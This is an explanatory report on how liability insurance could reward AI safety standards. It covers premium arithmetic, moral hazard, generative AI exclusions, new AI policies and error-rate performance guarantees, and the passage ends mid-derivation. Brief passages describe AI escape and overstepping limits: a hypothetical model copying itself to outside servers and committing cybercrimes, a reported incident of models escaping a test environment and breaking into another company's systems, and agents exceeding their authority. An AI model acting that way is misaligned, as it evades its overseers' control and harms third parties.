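# Insurance premiums and coverage terms as rewards for adopting AI safety standards

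## How insurance can reward a developer for being safer

Liability insurance pays the damages that a company owes when it harms someone else. The company pays a fixed sum, the premium, usually once a year, and the insurer takes on the risk of a much larger bill. An insurer therefore loses money when its customers are careless, which gives it a reason to find out who is careful and to offer those customers better terms. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, traces the practice back to Philadelphia in the 1700s, where fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, and so has a stake in the idea.)

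Some researchers and insurers want to use insurance to reward artificial intelligence companies for being safer. A company would adopt a safety standard, a written set of practices such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or guarding it against theft. An outside auditor would check that the company follows the standard, and the insurer would then charge the company less or cover it for more. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) argue that tying premiums to standards and certification would give developers a financial reason to put responsible development first. The hardest case is the frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

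### What goes into a premium

A grocer knows what a can of soup cost before selling it. An insurer learns what a policy cost only after the claims come in, sometimes years later, so it has to price from estimates. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, give the basic equation:

premium = expected losses + claim-handling costs + underwriting expenses + profit

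The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Underwriting expenses include brokers' commissions, advertising, office costs and taxes. The insurer needs a profit because it must hold capital in case claims exceed premiums, and whoever supplies that capital wants a return. Werner and Modlin add that the equation should balance for each customer as well as for the whole book of business, so cover for a steelworker on a high-rise should cost more than cover for an office clerk.

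Insurers charge more when the probability of a loss is uncertain. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, measured this extra charge by asking US insurance professionals to price imaginary policies on houses threatened by flood, hurricane or fire, where each damaged house would cost $100,000 in claims. In one version, two modeling firms agreed that the yearly chance of damage was 1%. In another, the firms agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%. In a third, one firm estimated 0.5% and the other 2%. For a one-year contract, the professionals quoted 25% to 30% more on average when the probability was uncertain. For flood and hurricane, they quoted more when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range.

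Some of that surcharge may come from simple averaging. An insurer that gave 0.5% and 2% equal weight would put the risk at 1.25% and charge a quarter more than for a 1% risk, even if it were indifferent to the uncertainty. The prices were also hypothetical. Still, expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of four, so the surcharge for that risk is presumably larger.

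In a hypothetical example, a developer wants $10 million of cover, and any loss would use up the whole amount. The insurer estimates a 2% chance of a loss each year. The developer then installs a control, an auditor confirms that it works, and the insurer lowers its estimate to 1%.

| Part of the premium | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 |
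| Claim handling and underwriting expenses | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit on the capital held | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Charge for uncertainty | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Premium | $400,000 | $300,000 |

The control halves the risk, but the premium falls by only a quarter, from 4% to 3% of the limit (the most the insurer will pay). The trade calls this ratio the rate on line. In practice, the other charges in the premium might change too. Commissions are usually a percentage of the premium, so they would shrink a little. The charge for capital would hardly change, because the insurer must still be able to pay $10 million. A good audit might reduce the uncertainty charge by narrowing the range of plausible probabilities, but disagreement among experts over whether the control works might raise it. If the control and the audit together cost more than $100,000 a year, the discount alone does not cover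 them.

### The rewards an insurer can offer

An insurer can reward a careful customer in five ways: a lower premium, a higher limit, a lower deductible, the removal of an exclusion, or cover that it refuses to less careful customers. The developer in the example might be able to buy $20 million of cover when a less careful rival can get only $10 million. Its deductible, the part of each loss that the developer pays before the insurer pays anything, might drop from $1 million to $250,000. The insurer might also remove an exclusion, such as a clause under which it doesn't pay for harm done by an AI agent acting on its own.

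Access to insurance is probably the most powerful reward, because many companies cannot do business without it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that major construction projects stopped when insurers pulled back from terrorism risk after the attacks of September 11, 2001, since bank loans often required the cover. AI developers face a milder version of this pressure. Trout reports that general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to large corporate clients. But a corporate client has much less reason to ask whether its supplier is insured against a catastrophe that would mainly hurt strangers, so the threat of refusing that cover carries less weight.

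A higher limit or a lower deductible moves more of any future loss from the developer to the insurer, which gives the developer less reason to avoid the loss.

### Moral hazard, adverse selection and reinsurance

Economists call this weaker incentive moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Trout says the size of the effect depends mainly on the policy's limit. Insurers counter it by leaving part of the loss with the customer, pricing each customer's risk separately, monitoring behavior, making safety practices a condition of coverage, and refusing claims from customers who broke the conditions. In other industries, these efforts have sometimes prevented more harm than the insurance caused, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect, and sometimes failed to do so.

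Adverse selection occurs when riskier customers are more likely to buy insurance. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a loss and another has a 3% chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart and charges both for a 2% risk. The safer developer finds this too expensive and doesn't buy. The insurer is left covering a 3% risk at a 2% price, so it must charge more. An audited standard could help by letting the safer developer prove that it is safer. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) describes how much of what liability insurers demand of their customers is meant to reduce either adverse selection or moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured.

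Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A company that has sold a $10 million policy might pass $8 million of the risk to a reinsurer, along with part of the premium. This lets it sell policies with higher limits than its own capital would support. The insurer includes the cost of reinsurance in the customer's price, so a developer's terms can depend on a reinsurer it never deals with. If reinsurers give no credit for an audit, the insurer has little room to give any.

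### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person can lose at most $30,000, so causing $100,000 of harm is no worse for them than causing $30,000 of harm.

Let x be the cost of a company's precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. Suppose the company has no insurance, is risk neutral, and must pay for any accident whether or not it was at fault. If its assets y are less than L, it can lose only y, so it will minimize x + p(x)y and spend too little on precautions.

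Insurance could fix this problem by charging the company every year for the whole expected harm, but the company has little incentive to buy it. If Shavell's injurer bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward $70,000 of damages that the injurer would never have paid anyway. Going uninsured can therefore be rational, which is one reason some proposals would make insurance compulsory. The largest AI developers probably don't fit this description. Trout finds little sign that they are judgment-proof for losses of a size that private insurers could cover, given their enormous assets. A smaller developer might well be judgment-proof, and a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt any developer.

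### Why liability comes first

Insurance can reward a developer for being safer only if someone can make the developer pay for harm. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a California policy paper, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that companies that do not expect to be held liable for a harm have no reason to insure against it and too little reason to prevent it. Requiring them to buy insurance does not fix this. If courts never award damages for some kind of harm, the insurer never pays for it, and the premium will not rise with the risk. The same would happen if legislators gave developers a safe harbor, meaning protection from lawsuits in return for meeting a standard. Weil and Arnold favor liability as a policy tool in general, but this part of their argument relies only on the premium equation, in which the expected loss is zero when there are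 no payouts.

In the United States, the relevant law is mostly tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages and applies unless a statute provides otherwise, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out. Under negligence, a company must take reasonable care, and a Lawfare analysis concludes that frontier developers already owe this duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. To decide what is reasonable, courts weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of further precautions, as Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, explains. Product liability is stricter because it makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from a defective design, a manufacturing fault or poor warnings, even if they were careful. It is unsettled how far either doctrine applies to AI. The answer may depend largely on whether a court regards a model as a product or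 a service, and Weil and colleagues noted in 2024 that no court had yet found a manufacturing defect in software. Developers also dispute that they have a duty when a user does the harm. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Legislators may change the rules. A Rhode Island bill described in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* would make developers liable for injuries to non-users if the AI's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a person.

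Lawsuits are already a real risk for AI developers. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending against OpenAI in June 2026. Florida became the first state to sue the company that month. Courts had by then rejected chatbot makers' attempts to claim protection under Section 230, the statute that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reported that eight more states sued in October, making many claims similar to those they had just settled with Meta. These cases give insurers some idea of what harm to a chatbot's users might cost, but they are much less useful for estimating the cost of a catastrophe, because there are no past claims for one.

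The type of liability also affects whether companies want insurance and whether insurers spend on safety. In Shavell's model, a company under a clear negligence rule takes due care, owes nothing, and so doesn't need insurance. Companies would still want insurance if they are risk-averse and can't tell what a court will accept as due care, which is roughly the position of AI developers. Some of the current demand may therefore come from the vagueness of the law. Trout would prefer liability without fault for AI catastrophes, arguing that under a negligence rule, insurers sometimes get more from spending on lawyers than on safety.

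### Frontier developers and deployers

Most AI insurance now on sale is for deployers, the businesses that use a model they did not train or build a product on one, while most policy proposals are about frontier developers. These are very different customers, but evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other.

Deployers are numerous, and many of their losses are modest and unrelated, such as a chatbot misquoting a price or a coding tool introducing a bug. An insurer can pool thousands of these risks and learn from the claims. But there are so few frontier developers that one bad loss could wipe out many years of premiums from all of them. Weil and colleagues also expect many firms to build their AI agents on a handful of underlying models, so a flaw in one model could cause losses at many businesses at once. An insurer that covers many deployers would receive all those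 claims together.

Some accidents would involve no deployer. Trout imagines a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims are not the developer's customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Trout argues that insurers have the most to add in such cases because the market puts so little pressure on the developer.

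### Size and visibility

Insurance can make a frontier developer safer only if the reward is large enough to change what the company does and the insurer can see what it is rewarding.

A saving of $100,000 may matter to a startup with one product, but it is negligible to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. A reward for a frontier developer would therefore have to be far larger or take a form other than a discount.

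In Shavell's 1986 model, if the insurer can observe care and price it, companies that dislike risk and have enough assets buy full cover and take the right amount of care. If it cannot, they buy partial cover and generally take too little care. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) extends this result to compulsory insurance, which tends to improve care where insurers can observe it and weaken the incentive for care where they cannot. Requiring insurance without real inspection could therefore leave developers less careful than before. The 1986 paper gives the example of a nuclear plant, where an insurer can easily check that a safety device is in place but may not know how well the utility trains its operators. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that an AI developer keeps its models behind certain security controls, but will find it much harder to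 judge whether managers would delay a launch over a worrying test result.

Trout thinks that insurance could do some good even when the insurer knows little about a developer's safety. Premiums based on crude measures such as company size and scale of deployment still rise as a company does more, which slows a race between developers somewhat. But these premiums don't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, so a developer could lower its premium by deploying less but not by meeting a standard.

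## The AI cover now on sale and the exclusions around it

Most businesses that use AI have insurance policies that do not mention it. The industry calls any protection under these policies "silent" AI cover. Because the policies neither grant nor exclude this cover, neither side can be sure whether the insurer must pay until someone makes a claim. During 2026, many insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI losses from ordinary policies, while a smaller group began selling affirmative cover, which explicitly covers AI losses. Both changes give insurers something to offer in return for safer behavior.

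### Silent AI

AI mistakes usually cause familiar kinds of business loss, which businesses already buy policies to cover. The insurer Chubb lists the policies that might apply in a guide for risk managers. Cyber insurance covers privacy breaches. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers a supplier's bad advice or faulty work. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, for example for exaggerating what its AI can do. General liability insurance covers injuries to people and damage to property, along with "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Coverage under each policy can be disputed, as these invented cases show.

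| Loss | Policy that might pay | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers trick an AI tool into revealing customer records | Cyber | Whether this was a "security failure" if AI was only one of the causes |
| A software firm's AI gives a client wrong figures | Technology E&O | Whether an AI error is part of the firm's "professional services" |
| A clerk pays a fraudster after a call from a cloned voice | Crime | Whether a synthetic voice can give an "instruction" |
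| Investors sue over inflated claims about a company's AI | D&O | Whether the cyber insurer should pay instead |
| A chatbot's advice leads to an injury | General liability | Whether wording older than generative AI reaches it |

Some losses could fall under several policies. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects that a privacy claim over biometric data might trigger cyber, technology errors and omissions (E&O) or general liability cover, which gives each insurer a reason to argue that another should pay.

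AI agents, which take actions without a person approving each one, make the wording even harder to apply. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that corporate security chiefs were afterwards advised to check how their cyber and E&O policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the insurer may owe nothing for what an agent does.

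Silent cover cannot reward safe practice, because the insurer has not priced the AI risk. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price this risk. CSIS also cites an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. AIUC has a commercial interest in that estimate because it sells explicit AI cover, but GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also describes agent risk as largely unpriced. A business that lets an agent make payments unsupervised probably pays the same premium as one that checks every payment.

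Insurers have not yet paid much for AI-related losses. In October, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" while arguing against broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer added that where AI is just a new form of an old risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss.

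### What the exclusions bar

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard policy wording used across the US market. It published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48 (ISO's *Exclusion*, 2025), removes only cover for personal and advertising injury and leaves cover for bodily injury and property damage in place. The third, CG 35 08, removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and finished work.

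PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording of all three. Each defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which would include nearly any chatbot or coding tool. None specifies who must have used the AI, so on its face the exclusion could apply when only a supplier used it. According to PropertyCasualty360, attaching one of the forms will generally reduce a customer's cover, since the old wording did not exclude AI. ISO presents them as optional tools that clarify what general liability insurance was never supposed to cover.

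Using AI for a small part of a job may be enough to exclude a claim. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay.

The forms also contain no exception for a company that tests its AI, keeps a person in charge of it or passes an audit. Once an insurer attaches CG 40 47, careful and careless customers lose the same cover. But the insurer chooses which customers get the form. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", the trade association for independent insurance agents, reports that underwriters treat such forms as "back-pocket" tools and may apply them only to high-risk accounts. That would reward safer customers informally,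 but a company would have trouble finding out how to qualify. The article also reports the data firm Insuraviews's prediction that insurers will eventually split their exclusions into blanket ones and ones that restore cover for disclosed and auditable AI use. The second kind would be much closer to a reward for meeting a standard.

Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley's, for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies, bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS notes that the insurer can invoke it if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI played a part. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion also extends to the customer's own AI policies and procedures. A board accused of supervising AI badly could therefore have no cover for that claim.

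AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that events leading to claims would probably become more common. It also said that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Great American made a similar request, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which draws on the same Financial Times story. By April 2026, Insuraviews counted Great American among the most active filers of AI exclusions.

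Other insurers cover AI losses but cap that coverage at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. More exclusions are coming. CSIS reports that on July 10, 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

### How far the exclusions have spread

The best count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, which found 4,078 state-level filing records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. One insurer filing the same form in twenty states would presumably produce twenty records, so the number of insurers is much smaller. CSIS puts the number at more than 60 for 2026.

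An insurer is allowed to use a form that is in force, but nobody seems to know how many customers have one on their policies. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, goes further than the article's figures, which are again the filing records. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, describes CG 40 47 as "beginning to appear" on policies, which is probably about right.

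Published approval rates differ widely. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved about 41% of filings from January 1 to April 21 and refused less than 1%. More than half of the filings in the Insuraviews sample were apparently still undecided, so the two figures may have different denominators. Regulators rarely refuse a filing, and when they do, the usual reasons are overly broad language or a missing definition of generative AI.

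Competition may limit the spread of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to quickly add some form of AI exclusion to most kinds of policy. But she told Insurance Journal that a sweeping exclusion could make a policy hard to sell when nearly every business uses AI. Some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead. Lam defends exclusions, arguing that an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all.

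### Policies that name AI losses

Cowbell, a cyber insurer, announced a separate AI liability policy in November 2026 for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists what counts as an "AI Incident". Cowbell may pay when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, produces inaccurate or unsafe output, or discriminates. It may also pay when an attacker manipulates the tool or the model's performance gradually declines. The policy covers the customer's own losses and claims by others. In one of Cowbell's examples, an accounts agent misreads approval statuses and pays a supplier for canceled orders, and the supplier then goes bankrupt while still holding the money.

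Cowbell assesses applicants on three "Cowbell Factors": how well they monitor their AI tools, how much authority the tools have, and what controls govern them. It can collect some of this information through software connections to tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and this should be more reliable than using a questionnaire. But Bacudo's report doesn't give the policy's limit or price, or a discount for any particular control. So a business can't work out whether tighter supervision of its agents would pay for itself, even though it might help its application.

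Cowbell also names AI incidents in Prime One, a cyber policy it launched in April for companies with yearly revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. Cowbell (2026) advertises limits up to $10 million.

In June 2026, the London-based specialty insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its existing product lines. This removes some of the doubt customers had about whether a policy that doesn't mention AI covers AI losses. CSIS treats the change as an example of insurers offering cover in return for good governance, but doesn't identify any safety practice that earns CFC customers better terms.

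Testudo, a startup, launched its policy in January 2026 with the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT. It sells to medium and large companies that deploy generative AI, and a lawsuit triggers payment. The policy is "claims-made", so the claim must arrive during the policy period, though the AI's mistake can predate it. An insurer learns its costs sooner this way than under a policy that pays for old incidents whenever the claims surface. Testudo also compiles data on AI lawsuits, and its count of US generative AI cases rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. It can use this data to set prices, though the data would show much more about which businesses attract lawsuits than about which safeguards prevent them.

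HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, comes closest to replacing the coverage that CG 40 47 removes. Its small-business policy, launched in March, covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. In one of HSB's examples, a chatbot-written guide to installing an appliance leads to water damage.

Specialty AI insurance policies are small. CSIS finds that the maximum cover per customer is $25 million to $50 million, with AIUC offering the higher limit. Munich Re and the startup Armilla also sell cover tied to an AI system's measured performance.

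The insurer QBE offers the clearest reward for a named practice. It offers to cover fines under the European Union's AI Act if the customer can show that it follows the Act's governance rules. But companies already have to obey the Act, and regulators fine them for breaking its rules, so the condition may remove much of the cover. Legislators have also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

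Other insurers collect information about safeguards without promising a specific reward for them. Beazley's underwriters now require applicants to answer structured questions about AI governance to get cover, but CSIS does not identify an answer that earns a lower price. Klaimee, a startup that insures AI agents, advertises a direct link between an agent's risk score and the price of its insurance. If the score tracks real risk, this is the most direct way to reward safety through premiums, but a launch announcement is not enough to establish that it does.

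### Whether exclusions slow adoption or improve safety

CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing coverage, and that this will slow AI adoption because so many businesses depend on insurance. The report compares this with the 2012 sanctions that sharply reduced Iran's exports by denying tankers carrying Iranian oil the liability insurance that ports required.

CSIS explains the withdrawal using nine criteria for an insurable risk that Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re set out in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI fails three of them outright. One is the maximum possible loss, because so many customers rely on the same few models. Another is information, because customers know how they use AI and insurers mostly don't. CSIS is inconsistent about the third, naming the frequency of losses in one place and their average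 size in another. Size is clearly a problem, because losses vary so widely. False or fabricated AI content cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and the engineering firm Arup $25 million. CSIS regards the lack of information as the most basic failure, since the others become easier to fix once insurers can see what their customers do.

The claim about adoption is still a forecast. CSIS says that existing policies generally cover AI and that the coming renewals could be the first in which exclusions are normal. According to Rosanes, 38% of contractors in a 2026 industry survey reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% a year earlier. So the filings did not visibly deter them, though few contractors could have been affected by an exclusion by then. The tanker comparison is also imperfect, because a ship without liability cover could not dock, whereas a contractor with an AI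 exclusion still has a general liability policy to show its clients. But Gallagher warns that the gap could affect whether construction firms meet their contracts or qualify to bid, which would make the two cases more alike.

Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, takes the more hopeful view that exclusions push companies toward better controls. A company that must pay for its own AI failures has a reason to keep people in charge of important decisions and to have its systems tested independently. Losing insurance removes moral hazard, but it puts much less pressure on a small business with too few assets to pay a court judgment.

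Riedenstein's evidence is mainly advice that consultants and board advisers posted online, which doesn't show that companies followed it. The incentive also works only on companies that know about the exclusion. Insurers can add one in the fine print at renewal, and Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Riedenstein accepts that adoption may slow temporarily, and CSIS thinks good standards would make AI insurable. But Riedenstein expects the loss of cover to give the industry a reason to write those standards, while CSIS doubts that this will happen quickly without public help, including a national database of AI incidents and licensed bodies to verify companies' safeguards.

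Even if exclusions do make deployers more careful, they may put little pressure on the frontier developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that OpenAI's competitors offer comparable terms. Developers do protect customers against intellectual property claims, but the cap usually applies to claims for bodily injury or discrimination. A deployer that loses its cover could demand better terms or a safer model, but it has only a handful of developers to choose from, and CSIS finds that even large companies accept terms from these developers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

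## Insuring a measured error rate, and why that does not price catastrophe

Few AI insurers publish any link between a customer's safeguards and its premium. The clearest exception is the performance guarantee, which pays when an AI system makes more errors than its maker promised. The insurer can price it from a measured error rate. Munich Re has sold this cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that aiSure had few buyers at first, and that sales grew as more companies adopted machine learning.

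### How a performance guarantee works

In one version of aiSure, an AI vendor promises its customers a level of performance, for example that its software will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the software falls short, Munich Re pays for the customers' losses. In another version, a company insures AI that it built for its own use, such as a carmaker's system for final quality checks.

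The insurer and the vendor first agree on what counts as an error. This is fairly easy for fraud detection but harder for a chatbot, which can answer the same question acceptably in many ways. Munich Re's white paper *Insuring Generative AI* recommends tying the guarantee to one task, restricting the topics and format of queries, and defining false or harmful output in advance, so that each answer either passes or fails.

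The vendor then tests the system on the whole range of inputs it will face, or at least a representative sample. Munich Re also looks at how the vendor built the model and what might go wrong with it later. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the quality of the model and the stability of its performance determine the premium. Stability matters because a good average can hide a bad month or a bad result for one group of customers. The slides for *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), by Munich Re's lead underwriter for AI risks in North America, list stress tests and variation over time and across subsets of the data as things to check.

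The guaranteed threshold is higher than the expected error rate, because every model makes some errors and the vendor can budget for those. Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, an insurer that sells cover of up to €15 million with aiSure, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold is set separately for each model and guarantee.

Someone has to keep measuring the error rate during the policy, because customers may start sending the system different inputs or the underlying model's supplier may update it. Munich Re says it can respond to a worse underlying model by pausing the guarantee, moving the threshold or changing the fee. This limits the insurer's risk, but a customer whose guarantee is paused loses its cover just when the system is getting worse.

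Payment depends on measured performance, so the insurer doesn't need a long investigation into what went wrong, as Reinsurance News explains, and no one has to sue.

### Estimating the error rate

Munich Re points readers to two of its research papers on this problem. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) examines ways to estimate how often a model puts something in the wrong category. Many models output a confidence score with each answer, but the scores are often too high, so an insurer that relied on them would charge too little. The researchers compared several ways to correct the scores using labeled examples that the model had not seen in training. Their own method tended to err on the side of caution in experiments, though they could not prove that it always would.

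Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, did prove such a result for models that predict a number, such as the health of a battery. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on examples with known answers and record how far off each prediction is.
2. For each new input, use those past misses to estimate the chance that the true value lies outside the tolerated range.
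3. Average these chances over a set of inputs that represents real use.

One standard method for the first step gives a result that, in expectation, is never lower than the true failure rate. It requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed, which is useful to an insurer that covers many kinds of model. But it applies only to the average over all inputs. A model with a 1% failure rate might fail on a random 1% of cases, or it might fail every time on one unusual kind of case that makes up 1% of its work.

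### A worked premium

Suppose a vendor's document-sorting tool makes 30 errors in 1,000 representative test cases. The vendor guarantees that errors will stay at or below 5% over the next year, and the insurer will pay $100,000 for each percentage point above that. At a 7% error rate, it would pay $200,000.

The measured error rate is 3%, and its standard error (the typical gap between a measured rate and the true one) is

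√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.54 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 1.9% to 4.1%. The guarantee is nearly four standard errors above the estimate. If next year's documents were just like the test documents, the insurer's expected payout would be less than $50.

Almost all the risk therefore comes from drift. Suppose the insurer has seen similar tools and thinks that the error rate in use will differ from the tested rate with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Combining the two sources of uncertainty gives s = √(0.54² + 1²) ≈ 1.14 points. If the result follows a normal curve, then

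expected payout = $100,000 × s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where z = (5 − 3)/s

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The expected payout is about $1,800. A cautious insurer might instead assume that the true tested rate is at the top of the confidence interval, 4.1%, which raises the expected payout to $9,300. The premium in the table is this higher figure plus $5,000 for assessment, administration and profit.

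| | 30 errors in 1,000 tests | 300 errors in 10,000 tests | 20 errors in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 1.9% to 4.1% | 2.7% to 3.3% | 1.1% to 2.9% |
| Expected payout, best estimate | $1,800 | $900 | $100 |
| Expected payout, cautious estimate | $9,300 | $2,000 | $600 |
| Approximate premium | $14,300 | $7,000 | $5,600 |

Ten times as much testing halves the premium at the same measured error rate. A more accurate tool lowers it further. The numbers are invented, and Munich Re doesn't publish its formula, but any insurer that prices from test results will reward vendors in roughly this way.

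The assumption about drift matters more than anything else in the calculation. If the standard deviation of drift is two points instead of one, the best-estimate payout rises from $1,800 to about $18,400, and the extra 9,000 tests reduce it only to $16,800. Such a vendor would save more by showing that it can catch drift early than by running the extra tests.

So the premium can reward a company for building a more reliable product. In Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, Michael von Gablenz, who heads the insurer's AI insurance team, describes the premium as a "soft regulation" signal of model quality. That seems fair for a narrow tool with thousands of test results.

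### Armilla's move from guarantees to liability

Armilla, a Canadian startup, sells AI insurance on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large or unusual risks. Armilla began with a warranty on AI products, which grew into a liability policy launched in April 2025, according to Chaucer, one of the policy's insurers. The policy pays legal fees and damages when a customer or someone else sues over harm from an underperforming AI tool.

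A single mistake was not enough to trigger that policy. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times report that appears on Armilla's site, gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Air Canada had to honor a discount its chatbot made up, and Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss only if the chatbot had done worse than expected. A company could therefore lose a lawsuit over one bad answer from an otherwise excellent chatbot and get nothing from the insurer. Chaucer's Tom Graham said the insurer would turn away systems that seemed too likely to break down, which rewards reliability through access to coverage as well as price.

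The policy has since become much broader. Armilla (2026) raised the limit to $25 million per organization and described the new cover as "all risks". The cover names wrong decisions by AI agents, leaks of private data, property damage and investigations under AI laws. Armilla says that in February 2026 it and Chaucer also began selling this cover alongside Chaucer's cyber and technology errors and omissions insurance, with rules agreed in advance about which policy pays for what.

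Each Armilla policy still comes with an independent evaluation of the AI system. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026), by two Armilla authors, says the company turns measurements of performance, controls and governance into coverage terms and prices. The article doesn't state a discount for any of these. It is also harder to see how an insurer could use a measured error rate to price some of the newer cover. A chatbot's accuracy is a reasonable guide to how often it will misquote a fare, but a much poorer guide to the size of a regulator's fine. Munich Re has the same problem with discrimination claims, noting that a model can do well on the agreed measure of fairness and still be found discriminatory in court, because the law defines discrimination differently.

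### What a clean test record leaves open

Munich Re describes performance cover as suited to frequent, small losses. Catastrophes are rare and large, and the test data normally contains none.

Suppose a system has a true failure rate of p and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

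(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

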